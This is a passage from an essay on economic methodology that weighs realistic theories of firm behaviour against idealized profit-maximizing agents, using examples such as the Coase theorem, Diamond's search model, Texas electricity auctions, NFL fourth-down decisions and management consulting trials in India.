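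The theory also predicts that an industry's full response to a rise in wages will take much longer than its first reaction. At first, firms follow their old rules. Some then search for methods that use less labor, and over the years the firms that already used less labor grow relative to the others.

### Many ways to be irrational

People who prefer idealized agents can fairly reply that their theory picks out one price in advance. Anyone who knows the textbook firm's cost and demand can work out its best price without meeting the manager. But a firm can miss that price in countless ways, so a realist who already knows what it charged can nearly always find a rule that fits. If the firm charges 23, the realist can say the manager was satisficing. If it charges 25, the explanation can be that the manager was on commission, and if it charges 40, that the manager was doubling the full cost.

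Simon admitted part of this, saying that organizations differ in how they decide, that one organization may decide differently in different situations, and that nobody knew how to use case studies as a formal test. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made a similar complaint about Coase's theory, objecting that transaction costs were so loosely defined that economists could use them to explain anything after the fact. Tadelis and Williamson (2011), in *Theories of Firm and Market Organization*, largely agree about the 1937 version of the theory.

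One answer is that perfect rationality is not always well defined. When a few firms watch each other's prices, the best price for each depends on what it expects the others to do, and Simon thought game theory had shown that there is often no single rational choice. Idealized theories can also need extra assumptions to fit the facts. For example, the pay of top executives rises with the logarithm of company size, but economists derived this from profit maximization only by making special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed.

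Simon's own explanation was that custom fixes the ratio between a manager's pay and that of the people directly below. Suppose the ratio is 1.5 and each manager has ten subordinates. The head of a firm with 1,000 ordinary workers is three levels above them and earns about 3.4 times their wage. With 10,000 workers there is one more level, and the head earns about 5.1 times their wage. The theory is simple and leaves little room for adjustment, but it too explained facts that economists already knew.

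Another answer is to make the realistic theory specific enough that evidence could contradict it. Oliver Williamson, who had studied at Carnegie, did this for transaction costs. He predicted that a firm would tend to make a component itself if buying it would leave the firm and its supplier unable to replace each other easily. Tadelis and Williamson cite a 2008 count of more than 900 tests of the theory, though the count does not show how many it passed. They also discuss Boeing, which had an outside company design and make fuselage parts for the Dreamliner, ran into long delays, and bought the operation in 2009. They write that the theory would have predicted trouble, but they made this claim after the delays had occurred.

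Cyert and March made a riskier prediction in their 1963 book. They studied how one department of a large store set its prices. For ordinary goods, the buyer divided the cost by 0.6 and moved to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $6 sold for $9.95. They wrote this and a few related rules into a model, drew 197 invoices at random, and predicted the price of each item. The model was right to the penny for 188 of them, or 95 percent. The prediction could easily have failed, and no economist could have calculated the profit-maximizing prices for comparison.

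Unlike the textbook calculation, the rule also implies that a 10-cent rise in the cost of the $6 item leaves the price at $9.95, while a 60-cent rise increases the price by a full dollar.

But Cyert and March had learned the rules from the department whose prices they predicted. Another store might divide by 0.55, and this one might change its rule if a competitor opened across the street. To predict prices across retail, an economist would also need to know how stores choose their rules and when they drop them.

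## The case for idealization as isolation and as a benchmark

The rule Cyert and March discovered turns a cost of $6 into a price of $9.95, but it doesn't explain why no store charges $60 for the same item. Most economists would answer that customers would buy it elsewhere. To study how strongly this limits the price, they imagine a firm in which nothing else can affect it. The manager of this textbook firm knows everything and never makes a mistake, so if the price stops at 30, the loss of customers must be the reason.

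The theory's false assumptions are useful if they separate one cause from the others or provide a standard of comparison for real cases. An economist who defends the theory in this way doesn't have to claim that it predicts real prices, as Friedman did, or that it describes how managers think, as Simon wanted.

### Tendencies and isolation

John Stuart Mill thought that too many causes act on an economy at once for economists to predict events reliably, but that they could still work out what each cause tends to do.

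Suppose the textbook firm's unit cost rises from 10 to 14, which raises the best price by 2. In the same month, customers become less interested in the product, so sales would fall to zero at a price of 46 instead of 50. This lowers the best price by 2, so the two changes cancel out and the price stays at 30. Someone who looked only at the price would wrongly conclude that costs don't matter.

Mill compared such cases to mechanics, where the effect of two forces is the sum of their separate effects. In *Credible Worlds*, the economist Robert Sugden (2000) explains that if causes always add up, an effect worked out in one artificial setting will be the same in every other setting. But he finds Mill's argument that social causes do add up inadequate. Mill reasoned that societies are made of individuals, which shows only that facts about a society are facts about its members.

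Mäki argues that theorizing and experimenting have a similar structure. A chemist uses a sealed flask to keep out air and moisture, while an economist, who cannot seal off a market, assumes the disturbances away. Mäki got the idea partly from Johann von Thünen, a German landowner who in 1826 imagined a city on a plain with equally good soil everywhere, no rivers and no outside trade.

Suppose a hectare of vegetables on the plain around a city earns 60 before transport, and taking the crop to the city costs 4 per kilometer. A hectare of grain earns 30 and costs 1 per kilometer. At a distance of d kilometers, vegetables earn 60 − 4d after transport and grain earns 30 − d. Vegetables pay better within 10 kilometers of the city, and grain pays better from there out to 30, where farming stops. The city is therefore surrounded by a ring of vegetables and then a ring of grain. No real city has such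 a uniform plain, but the model holds soil, rivers and outside trade fixed, so only distance can explain the rings.

Sugden points out that this method requires the assumptions about the isolated cause to be true, though the assumptions that shut out disturbances may be false. If carrying vegetables did not cost more than carrying grain, the rings would explain nothing about farming near real cities.

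### Adding the complications back

Von Thünen then added a navigable river to his plain. Boats are cheaper than carts, so the rings stretch out along the water. Philosophers call this step de-idealization, and Ernan McMullin and Leszek Nowak made it central to the defense of false assumptions.

Korth (2025), in *The Issue of De-Idealization in Economic Modeling*, recounts McMullin's example of Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr at first assumed that the nucleus stays still while the electron circles it. This implied that a constant governing the wavelengths of light from an atom should be exactly 4 times as large for ionized helium as for hydrogen, but the measured ratio was 4.0016. A real nucleus moves slightly as the electron circles it, and when Bohr allowed for this, he also calculated 4.0016. McMullin thought that such corrections succeed only if the original model was right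 about the essentials. In Nowak's version of this process, scientists remove the false conditions one by one until those that remain account for only a small error.

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, doubt that economists can usually undo an idealization by adding back what they left out. An omitted factor may change the ones already in the model, and then they have to rebuild the model. Adding the cost of billing back to the textbook firm only moves the price from 30 to 30.10. But if the economist adds back a rival, the number of customers who will pay 30 depends on the rival's price, which may depend on this firm's. The firm no longer has a single demand curve to start from.

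Others think the method can survive this objection. Peruzzi and Cevolani (2021), in *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*, support it with a case study of three models of industrial organization. Chua and Luo (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that physicists have several ways of checking an idealization without fully reversing it. Similarly, an economist can calculate that the price of 30 would move by 1 if the cost were wrong by 2, without knowing the true cost.

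### Credible worlds

Some models are hard to see as simplified versions of anything real. Sugden discusses two that he particularly admires.

In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from €0 to €10,000, and each car is worth 50 percent more to a buyer. At a price of €8,000, owners offer only cars worth up to €8,000 to them. The average car on offer is worth €4,000 to its owner and €6,000 to a buyer, so nobody will pay €8,000. If the price drops to €6,000, owners withdraw the better cars, and the average car on offer is worth €3,000 to its owner and €4,500 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold. If the owners were as ignorant as the buyers, the average car would be worth €5,000 to an owner and €7,500 to a buyer, and they could trade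 at any price in between.

Thomas Schelling's 1978 model needs only coins and a sheet of paper. Dimes and pennies represent people from two groups living on an 8-by-8 grid with some empty squares. A person is content if, for example, at least a third of their neighbors belong to their own group. The player moves anyone who isn't content to the nearest empty square where they would be. Sugden ran the model on a computer and confirmed that the groups nearly always end up in sharply separate districts, even when the rule lets people be content in the minority.

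Sugden points out that an economist couldn't turn Norwich into Schelling's checkerboard by removing features from it, because Schelling invented the grid. He therefore prefers to think of the model as an additional city. Someone who has seen segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden thinks we can reason in the same way from an imaginary city, if that city could exist. He compares a good model to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but behave as people might. The model's assumptions must fit together and fit what we know about causes in the real world.

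This describes well how such models persuade people, but a believable story can still be wrong. Sugden himself notes that Akerlof gave no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know much more about them than buyers do. Akerlof also did not show that guarantees and similar arrangements fail to solve the problem in that market. An economist could write an equally believable story in which sellers offer guarantees and every car finds a buyer.

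### When the extra assumptions produce the result

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long defended unrealistic models by comparing them to Galileo's experiments, in which he rolled balls down a plane made as smooth as possible. Smoothing the plane removes friction and lets gravity act almost alone. But Cartwright (2007), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, warns that this comparison defends only some false assumptions. Many assumptions in economic models add details that the economist needs to get an answer, rather than removing a disturbance.

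In *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?*, Cartwright (2009) explains that economists need these details because little of interest follows from their few general principles. She considers it a bad bet to apply a conclusion to a real case if it depends on details that are false there.

*The limits of causal order, from economics to physics* (Cartwright, 2002) examines a model by the economist Christopher Pissarides, who wanted to show how a loss of skills could make unemployment persist. People out of work lose skills, employers who expect less skilled applicants create fewer jobs, and so one bad period for hiring leads to another. To derive this, Pissarides assumed that people are in the job market for only two periods and that everyone is unemployed, at least briefly, at the end of each. He also assumed a particular formula for how workers and jobs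 meet and a particular kind of wage bargain. Under these assumptions, the number of jobs depends on the present chance of finding work multiplied by the chance in the previous period. Cartwright argues that the details must be finely tuned even to establish that past hiring affects present hiring.

The textbook firm has a similar weakness. Its most profitable price rises by half of any increase in cost, from 30 to 32 when the cost goes from 10 to 14. This result depends on the straight demand line as well as on profit maximization. Suppose instead that the firm loses about 1.5 percent of its sales whenever it raises its price by 1 percent, and that it still sells 40 units at 30. The most profitable price is then always three times the unit cost, which is still 30 when the cost is 10 but 42 when the cost is 14. A manager who sets the price at three times the unit cost may therefore be maximizing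 profit, and an economist who predicted 32 would be wrong because of a line chosen for convenience. The effects of cost and demand also no longer add up, because the same increase in cost would raise the price by less if customers were more sensitive to price.

Economists can respond by changing a model's details to see which conclusions still hold. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) think this is the best description of how economists refine their models, and that the process gives them real knowledge. In the example, a higher cost still raises the price when the demand curve changes, but no longer by half of the cost increase. The method is limited because all the versions of a model may share the same false assumption.

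In *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, Cartwright (2025) recommends turning exact results into rough statements of what a cause tends to contribute. One of her examples is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each juror has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of 3 jurors is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. Later work extended the theorem to jurors who differ in ability and influence each other in certain ways. For the real world, Cartwright would conclude only that democratic decisions tend to have some advantage in finding the right answer. Even this conclusion needs care, because if all 101 jurors copy their opinion from the same newspaper, the majority is no more reliable than one juror.

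### Finding the gap in an argument

A model can also be useful to an economist who has no prediction to offer. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, give the example of a government that uses present sales to estimate the revenue from a planned tax. Suppose it plans to tax the textbook firm 4 per unit. The firm sells 40 units, so the government expects 160. But if the manager maximizes profit and demand is a straight line, the price rises to 32, sales fall to 36 and the tax raises 144. If the manager instead sets the price at three times cost, counting the tax as part of cost, the tax raises only 64. An economist who doesn't know how the manager sets the price can still tell the government that its estimate is right only if sales don't change.

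Gilboa and colleagues distinguish prediction from criticism by considering every plausible way of modeling a situation. A theory predicts an outcome if the outcome follows in all of those models. A theory can be used to criticize an argument if the argument works in only some of them, or in none.

The ultimatum game illustrates this. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. If both care only about money, the first player should offer very little and the second should accept. But the second player may refuse out of pride, or the first may want to be fair. Game theory alone therefore doesn't predict the offer, but it shows that a forecast of tiny offers depends on the assumption that players care only about money.

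This use of a model is modest and fairly safe, since nobody has to believe the assumptions. But it can show only that an argument is incomplete. The government's figure of 160 might still be nearly right if customers hardly respond to price.

### The Coase theorem

The best-known benchmark in this dispute comes from Coase, even though he distrusted blackboard economics. Following Arthur Pigou's treatment of factories whose smoke harms their neighbors, economists had mostly concluded that the government should make the owner pay for the damage, tax the smoke or keep factories out of residential areas. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that protecting the neighbors also harms the factory. He asked which harm was greater, starting with the example of cattle that stray onto a neighbor's crops.

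Suppose a steer is worth 30 a year to a rancher and destroys 50 worth of a farmer's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, keeping the steer brings in 30 and costs 50, so the rancher gets rid of it.

If the rancher does not have to pay for the damage, the farmer would pay up to 50 to have the steer gone, and the rancher would accept anything over 30. If they agree on 40, each is 10 better off than if the steer stayed. The steer goes whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for damage, because turning down 40 costs him as much as paying out 40 would. The law affects only how much money each of them ends up with. If the steer were worth 60 to the rancher, it would stay under either law.

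According to the Coase theorem, when bargaining costs nothing and legal rights are clear, people will reach the arrangement that produces the most value, no matter who holds the rights at the start.

Now suppose making the deal costs 25. Removing the steer would save 50 in crops and lose 30 in beef, a net gain of 20, so the deal isn't worth making.

| Cost of the deal | Rancher must pay for damage | Rancher need not pay |
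|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steer goes | Steer goes, after a payment |
| 19 | Steer goes | Steer goes, after a payment |
| 25 | Steer goes | Steer stays |

Once the cost exceeds 20, what happens to the steer depends on the law. Making ranchers pay is the better law here, but not always. In another of Coase's examples, a farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, and cattle destroy $3 of it. A rancher who must pay for the damage would do better to give the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land unplanted. If making that deal costs more than the $1 it would gain, the farmer keeps planting and spends $10 to grow a crop of which only $9 worth survives.

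Coase applied this reasoning to an English case of 1879, *Sturges v. Bridgman*. A confectioner had used noisy machinery in his kitchen for many years when the doctor next door built a consulting room against it. The noise made it hard to listen to patients' chests, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. The judges believed they were protecting the use of land for housing. Coase argued that with free bargaining, the confectioner could have bought permission to continue if the machinery was worth more to him than quiet was to the doctor. The ruling would therefore determine how people used the land only if bargaining cost too much.

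Coase called the absence of bargaining costs "a very unrealistic assumption", and in his Nobel lecture he described the theorem as a stepping stone to the study of an economy that has them. Many readers instead took it as a claim that private bargaining solves, in practice, the problems that Pigou's remedies address. The theorem shows that nobody would need those remedies if bargaining were free. Any argument for them must therefore depend on the cost of making deals, and must also count the costs of government action.

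When a deal costs too much, one owner might buy both the ranch and the farm and remove the steer without negotiating with anyone. The government might regulate the cattle, or everyone might put up with the damage. Coase believed economists overestimated the benefits of regulation, but he thought it could well help with smoke, which affects too many people for private deals to be practical. He wrote that only patient study of how markets, firms and governments handle such problems in practice could settle where to use regulation.

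### The nirvana fallacy

In 1969 Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana" approach for the mistake of comparing a real institution with an ideal one and treating the difference as a reason for change. He wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other.

If the steer stays because a deal would cost 25, the farmer and rancher together are 20 worse off than they would be if bargaining were free. A critic might call this a market failure of 20 and propose sending an inspector to remove the steer, but that would do more harm than good if the inspector costs 30. Changing the rule would be worthwhile if a court could do it for 5. The benchmark measures the possible gain, but it doesn't show whether any real institution could obtain it for less than 20.

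Demsetz was criticizing a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that competitive markets invest too little in invention. One of Arrow's reasons was that inventors cannot fully insure themselves against failure, since full insurance would give them less reason to try hard. Demsetz answered that this loss of effort is a real drawback of insurance, and that a government agency would also face it if it protected its researchers from failure. Calling the market inefficient for avoiding this loss compares it with a world in which people are different and would try just as hard when fully insured.

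Demsetz's warning can also be taken too far. If economists count every obstacle to improvement as an unavoidable cost, they will conclude that every existing arrangement is efficient, however bad it is. His comparison is informative only when they can name an alternative and estimate what it would cost.

### When a tiny cost changes the result

A market with small frictions can be far from a market with none. In Diamond's 1971 search model, a small cost of comparing two shops raises their price all the way to that of a single seller. The model is the standard warning against taking for granted that small frictions have small effects, which Simon's "principle of continuity of approximation" would suggest and which even someone who avoids Demsetz's fallacy may assume.

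Suppose many sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each buyer wants one unit and values it at 10. If buyers could see every price for free, any seller that charged more than the others would lose all its customers, and competition would push the price down to 0. But suppose each buyer gets one price quote free, from a seller picked at random, and pays 0.01 for each further quote. Buyers know what prices to expect in the market, but learn a particular seller's price only by getting a quote.

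1. Suppose every seller charges 0. One of them raises its price to 0.009. Its visitors could find a price of 0 elsewhere, but they would have to spend 0.01 to save 0.009, so they stay and buy. The seller now earns something, and a price of 0 cannot last.
2. The same reasoning applies if every seller charges 5, or any other price below 10. Each can add 0.009 without losing a customer.
3. Nor can different prices below 10 persist. The cheapest seller can add 0.009, because none of its visitors could save more than that by looking elsewhere. So even the lowest price in the market must be 10.
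4. At 10, nobody wants to change. A seller who asked for more would sell nothing. A seller who cut its price to 9 would attract no extra visitors, because buyers would not know about the cut until they had a quote. It would serve the same customers and earn 9 from each instead of 10.

The price is therefore 10, the sellers get the whole benefit of the trade, and no buyer pays for a second quote. Cutting the cost of a quote to 0.0001 does not change this, but if quotes are free, the price falls to 0. An economist who used free search as a benchmark for this market, where a quote costs 0.01, would predict a price that is too low by 10.

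The model suggests that one reason real shops rarely charge the most their customers would pay is that some buyers can compare prices without paying to search. The result requires every buyer to pay for a second quote. Suppose there are two sellers and 100 buyers, 20 of whom can see both prices for free. If both sellers charge 10, each serves 50 buyers and earns 500. A seller who cuts the price to 9.90 keeps its 40 other visitors, gets all 20 informed buyers and earns 594. AI agents that lower search costs may therefore matter more by making a second quote free for some buyers than by making it cheaper.

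The model's result also depends on the first quote being free. If that quote cost 0.01 too, buyers who expected a price of 10 would gain nothing by asking for it, so they would stay at home and there would be no market.

Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli found a similar problem with the Coase theorem in papers published in 2001 and 2006. They considered costs that each side must pay before bargaining begins, such as the cost of consulting a lawyer. Suppose the rancher doesn't have to pay for damage, and the farmer and the rancher must each spend 2 before they can talk. A deal would be worth 20, well above the total cost of 4. But if the rancher is such a tough negotiator that the farmer expects to get only 1 of the 20, the farmer will not spend 2 to get it, so they never meet and the steer stays. If the rancher can name a price and refuse to discuss it, the farmer expects to gain nothing,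 and even a cost of 0.01 would prevent the deal.

The rancher would gladly pay the farmer's 2 to get the talks started. But they would first have to agree on that payment, and if reaching that agreement also costs each of them something in advance, they face the same problem again.

If they expect to split the 20 evenly, each spends 2 to gain 10 and the deal can go ahead. So the theorem can still hold when there are small costs. That depends on whether each side's share of the gain covers its share of the costs, not only on the total cost. Anderlini and Felli's 2001 paper implies that the deal may fail even with an even split, because neither side has a reason to spend the 2 if it expects the other to stay away.

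## Do firms maximize profit?

The surveys by Hall and Hitch and by Lester recorded how businessmen described their decisions, but did not measure how much profit those decisions cost them. Simon doubted that economists could work out the best decision to compare with the one a firm made. In a few settings they now can, or can at least show that a different decision would have worked better.

### Small losses with large effects

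A firm's profit is a poor guide to whether the firm is maximizing it. Suppose the textbook manager always charges two and a half times the unit cost, which gives a price of 25 instead of the profit-maximizing 30. The firm earns 750, about 6 percent less than the maximum of 800. An economist who saw only the accounts would have trouble telling this manager from one who maximizes profit, because a late delivery or a wet summer could easily change profit by that much.

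At a price of 25, customers buy 50 units instead of 40, and the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay rises from 400 to 625. They therefore gain 225 from a mistake that loses the firm 50.

In 1985 George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory of recessions on this kind of difference. They called behavior near-rational if people would gain very little by changing it. When a textbook firm halves a pricing error, the profit it loses falls to a quarter, but the effect on its sales falls only to half. Small errors can therefore affect everyone else much more than they hurt the firm.

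Suppose a recession reduces what the textbook firm can sell by 4 units at every price. The profit-maximizing price falls from 30 to 29, and at that price the firm would sell 38 units and earn 722. If the manager leaves the price at 30, the firm sells 36 units and earns 720. The firm loses 0.3 percent of its profit, but its sales fall by 4 units instead of 2. If most firms do the same, the recession can be much deeper than it would be if they all maximized profit, though no manager has much reason to cut the price.

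### When a better choice costs something to find

In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, Della Vigna and Gentzkow (2017) found that most large American retail chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though customers in rich and poor towns respond differently to prices. They used sales records to estimate how sensitive each store's customers are to price, then calculated the most profitable prices. If sales fall by e percent when the price rises by 1 percent, the most profitable price is the unit cost times e/(e − 1). A store where e is 3 should charge 1.5 times the unit cost, and one where e is 2 should charge twice the unit cost. By this standard, the average chain gave up about 7 percent of its profit by not adapting prices to each store.

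Uniform pricing can raise prices for poorer customers even when it barely lowers a chain's profit. Suppose a chain has one store in a rich town, where customers buy 100 − 2P units at price P, and one in a poorer town, where they buy 80 − 2P. With a unit cost of 10, the most profitable prices are 30 and 25, and the stores earn 800 and 450. If the chain charges the same price in both, the best price is 27.50, and total profit falls by 2 percent, from 1,250 to 1,225. Customers in the poorer town then pay 10 percent more. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found the same pattern in real chains, where uniform pricing raised the prices that poorer households paid relative to richer ones.

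Someone who believes the chains maximize profit can answer that the calculation leaves out some costs. Setting thousands of prices separately for hundreds of stores takes managers' time. Customers may also resent a chain that charges more in their town than in the next one, and stop shopping there. Della Vigna and Gentzkow considered both explanations, along with advertising and unspoken agreements between rivals, and in 2017 found the most support for the first. In their 2019 version, they estimated that the median chain lost $16 million a year in profit, and emphasized managers' inertia and concern for the brand.

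Their data cannot rule out these explanations, because nobody has measured what local pricing would cost or how many customers it would offend. But the hidden cost would have to reach $16 million a year, enough for a chain to hire 80 analysts at $200,000 each. Economists also disagree about how common uniform pricing is. *Why Do Prices Differ Across Stores* (2026) contrasts this work with a 2008 study by Ellickson and Misra, who found more localized pricing that took account of who lived nearby. If some chains do price locally, the cost cannot be prohibitive for all of them.

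Economists have at least a rough figure for the hidden cost in the Texas electricity market. Power companies there sold most of their electricity under contracts, but 2 to 5 percent of it went through an auction that matched supply to last-minute changes in demand. Each company submitted a list of how much extra electricity it would generate at different prices. It could also offer to generate less when the price was low and buy the rest of the electricity it had promised its customers.

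Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, examined bids for early evening on weekdays from September 2001 to January 2003. They knew how efficiently each plant burned fuel and what the fuel cost, so they could calculate the cost of generating a little more or less. They also had the rivals' bids, so they could calculate how the price would respond to any bid a company made. From these they worked out each company's most profitable bid. They scored a company at 0 percent if it earned no more than it would have by staying out of the auction, and at 100 percent if it earned as much as possible.

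| Company | Possible gain ($ per hour) | Actual gain ($ per hour) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 4,333 | 3,422 | 79% |
| TXU | 3,159 | 1,243 | 39% |
| Central Power and Light | 2,407 | 185 | 8% |
| Guadalupe | 2,380 | 140 | 6% |
| Calpine | 2,214 | 820 | 37% |
| City of Bryan | 488 | 221 | 45% |
| South Houston Green Power | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Reliant, one of the two largest companies, came fairly close to the theory's prediction. But 23 of the 35 companies scored 20 percent or less, usually because they asked too much for extra power and offered too little to cut back. Guadalupe, for example, had a plant that could generate more for $28 a megawatt-hour, but in one auction it offered nothing extra until the price reached $33, so at a price of $31 it would have passed up a profit of $3 on every megawatt-hour.

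The companies had to bid without seeing their rivals' current bids, but this explains little of the shortfall. Hortaçsu and Puller calculated what each company would have earned by assuming that its rivals would bid as they had three days earlier, which it had the information to work out. Companies would have earned $1,193 an hour on average this way, compared with $1,204 for the best possible bids. Fear of risk doesn't explain the shortfall either, since in their model a company's best bid doesn't depend on how cautious it is.

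They think the best explanation is the cost of a trading desk. Someone in the market told them that even a simple one would cost about $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. That cost fully justifies South Houston Green Power's choice not to have one. If the firm had gained $60 in every hour of the year, it would have made about $526,000, which is less than the desk's annual running cost.

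The defense is weaker for Guadalupe, which missed about $2,240 of profit an hour. About 450 hours like those in the study, fewer than two per weekday, would have covered a desk's annual running costs. Other hours may have been less profitable, and a desk also has a setup cost, but Guadalupe could instead have paid a trading firm to bid for it. Several companies told Hortaçsu and Puller that they didn't have the resources to check how good their bids were. Such a company can hardly have compared the cost of a desk with the profit it was missing.

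*Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) returned to this market and estimated how sophisticated each company's bidding was. It found that sophistication depended on managers' education as well as company size. If the cost of a trading desk fully explained the differences, managers' education should matter much less.

The electricity in this auction cost 27 percent more to produce than necessary, because some plants that could generate cheaply stood idle while more expensive ones ran. Hortaçsu and Puller attribute 81 percent of the extra cost to poor bidding by the weaker bidders and 19 percent to the six best bidders' use of their power to influence prices. They had the data to calculate this for only 62 of 220 auctions. The result resembles Akerlof and Yellen's, except that many of these companies were losing most of what they could have gained in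 the auction, so their behavior could be near-rational only if there was a hidden cost.

### When the decision-maker wants something else

American football provides a case where a hidden drawback is hard to imagine. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball 10 yards, and if it succeeds it gets four more. On the fourth down, most teams either punt, kicking the ball far down the field so that their opponents start from a worse position, or try to kick it between two posts for a field goal, worth 3 points. A team can instead try for the remaining yards or for a touchdown, worth about 7 points. If it fails, the opponents take over where the play ended.

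Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used the records of 732 National Football League games from 1998 to 2000 to find out when teams should kick. He first estimated how many points having the ball at each place on the field is worth. This value is the average number of points the team scores before the next first down or kickoff, plus the value of the new situation if the team has the ball, or minus that value if the opponents do. Since each value depends on the others, he estimated them together. He used only the first quarter, when neither the clock nor the score much affects what a team should do.

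Suppose a team faces fourth down two yards from its opponents' goal line. A field goal is almost certain, but the kickoff that follows is worth 0.6 points to the opponents, so the net value is 2.4. A touchdown is worth 6.4 for the same reason, and the team has about a 45 percent chance of scoring one. If it fails, the opponents are stuck close to their own goal line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. Trying for the touchdown is therefore worth

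0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 = 3.7 points.

It would still be the better choice if the chance of success were only 20 percent. Teams in this position kicked all nine times.

Over the whole field, Romer found 1,068 fourth downs on which trying was better on average, and teams kicked on 959 of them. He estimated that better decisions throughout the game would bring a team slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. *What was lost?*, a later study with 13 years of data, matched teams that tried with similar teams that kicked and estimated the gain at about 0.4 wins a year.

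Coaches know things about their players that Romer did not, but this doesn't explain their choices, because then the few attempts they did make would have gone better than average, and they didn't. A preference for safe points doesn't explain the kicking either, because teams that were behind also kicked too often, even though they needed to take risks.

A better defense is that coaches were not trying to win as many games as possible. Marginal Revolution's *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004) points out that people can blame a coach for a failed attempt but never see the first down his team would have made if it hadn't punted. A coach who wants to keep his job may therefore punt. Fans may also hate failed gambles, in which case punting could maximize a team's profit even though it loses games.

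Romer calculated how strong such motives would have to be. With one yard to go, between 35 and 40 yards from the opponents' goal line, a team that punts has about a 51 percent chance of winning the game. A team that tries for the yard succeeds 64 percent of the time. Its chance of winning is 57 percent if it succeeds and 47 percent if it fails. To be indifferent between punting and trying, a coach would have to care roughly three times as much about a fall in the chance of winning as about an equal rise. Romer couldn't tell from his data whether coaches had such preferences or were just mistaken, but he suggested a test. As the analysis spread, coaches would change their decisions if they had been mistaken, but not if they had been following their preferences.

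Since the late 2010s, teams have tried to convert fourth downs much more often, which suggests that many earlier coaches were mistaken. But job security could also explain the change, because fans and owners who know the statistics have less reason to blame a coach for a failed attempt. An economist could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the coaches with the safest jobs changed first.

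### When managers do not know what they are missing

Researchers don't need to calculate a firm's best choice to show that it could do better. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared them with plants that did not get the full program. Comparing well-run firms with badly run ones would not have been enough, because profitable firms may attract better managers, as PEDL (2017), a research program on firms in poorer countries, points out.

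The consultants had plants record defects, track inventory and hold daily meetings about quality. Bloom and colleagues report that productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. The comparison plants received only a diagnosis of their problems. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policies, firms typically did not adopt the more complex practices after a diagnosis alone. The original shortfall was probably larger than the 17 percent gain, since a few months of advice presumably did not make the plants perfect.

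The consultants worked at reduced rates, and firms would normally have paid about $250,000. Annual profit rose by about $325,000, so even at full price the advice would have paid for itself in about nine months. The firms gave reasons other than cost for not adopting the practices earlier. According to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, firms seem to have doubted that simple measures such as counting defects would raise profits, and often had never heard of the less common practices. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative.

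We can still describe the owners as maximizing profit given what they knew, but only by dropping the idealized assumption of full information, which gives the theory most of its power to predict. To forecast what these plants would do, an economist would have had to ask which practices the owners had heard of and what they thought of them, as Simon would have recommended.

In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) revisited the plants nine years after the experiment. The original plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than the comparison plants. The most common reasons for dropping practices included managers leaving and directors lacking time. The first year's profit figure may not fully reflect the cost of directors' time. But many of the practices had spread to other plants within the same firms, which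 the owners probably would not have allowed if they thought the practices cost more than they were worth. Few of the practices had spread to other firms in the study.

### Where the theory predicts well

The theory was most accurate where the stakes were large and the decision-makers had the means to calculate. Reliant had a trading desk and a lot of money at stake in every auction. The retail chains ignored differences between their own stores, but DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that differences in average prices between chains were roughly what the theory predicts. Romer also cites studies of tennis serves and soccer penalty kicks that found no large departures from the best strategy. Opponents soon learn to anticipate a tennis player who serves to the same side too often, but nothing similar corrects a football coach who punts too often.

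Large stakes alone don't ensure that people or firms make the best decision. Football coaches earned about $3 million a year on average and made the same decision repeatedly, yet they still got it wrong. Central Power and Light could have gained more from the Texas auction than Calpine, but it captured a far smaller share of its potential gain. The theory does worst when a mistake looks like ordinary prudence and nobody calculates the loss.

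The remaining disputes are mostly about hidden costs, and economists could settle some of them by finding cases where the cost changes but the possible gain does not. If a retail chain buys software that sets local prices at almost no cost but still charges the same price everywhere, the cost of managers' time does not explain its uniform pricing. If a small power plant bids poorly because a trading desk is too expensive, its bids should improve as soon as a large company with a desk takes over the bidding. In India, consultants could offer to work for a share of the extra profit, so firms would risk no money on the advice. Firms that still refused would have to be short of directors' time or doubt that the advice would work.

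## Can market rules and competition make up for limited agents?

Many Texas power companies bid badly and most football coaches kicked too often, but a theory can be wrong about individuals and still right about a market. The rules of trading might push prices to the level the theory predicts, or competition might remove the firms that choose badly. This defense of idealized agents assumes less about real people than any other, because if either happens, economists can use the idealized agent as a shortcut to the right answer even though nobody resembles him.

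### Shoppers who choose at random

People buy less of a good when its price rises. Textbooks usually explain this by assuming that consumers pick the best combination of goods they can afford. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that people who choose at random would also, on average, buy less when the price rises.

Suppose each shopper has €60, and coffee costs €3 a cup. The shopper's budget line is

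3 × cups of coffee + money spent on other things = 60.

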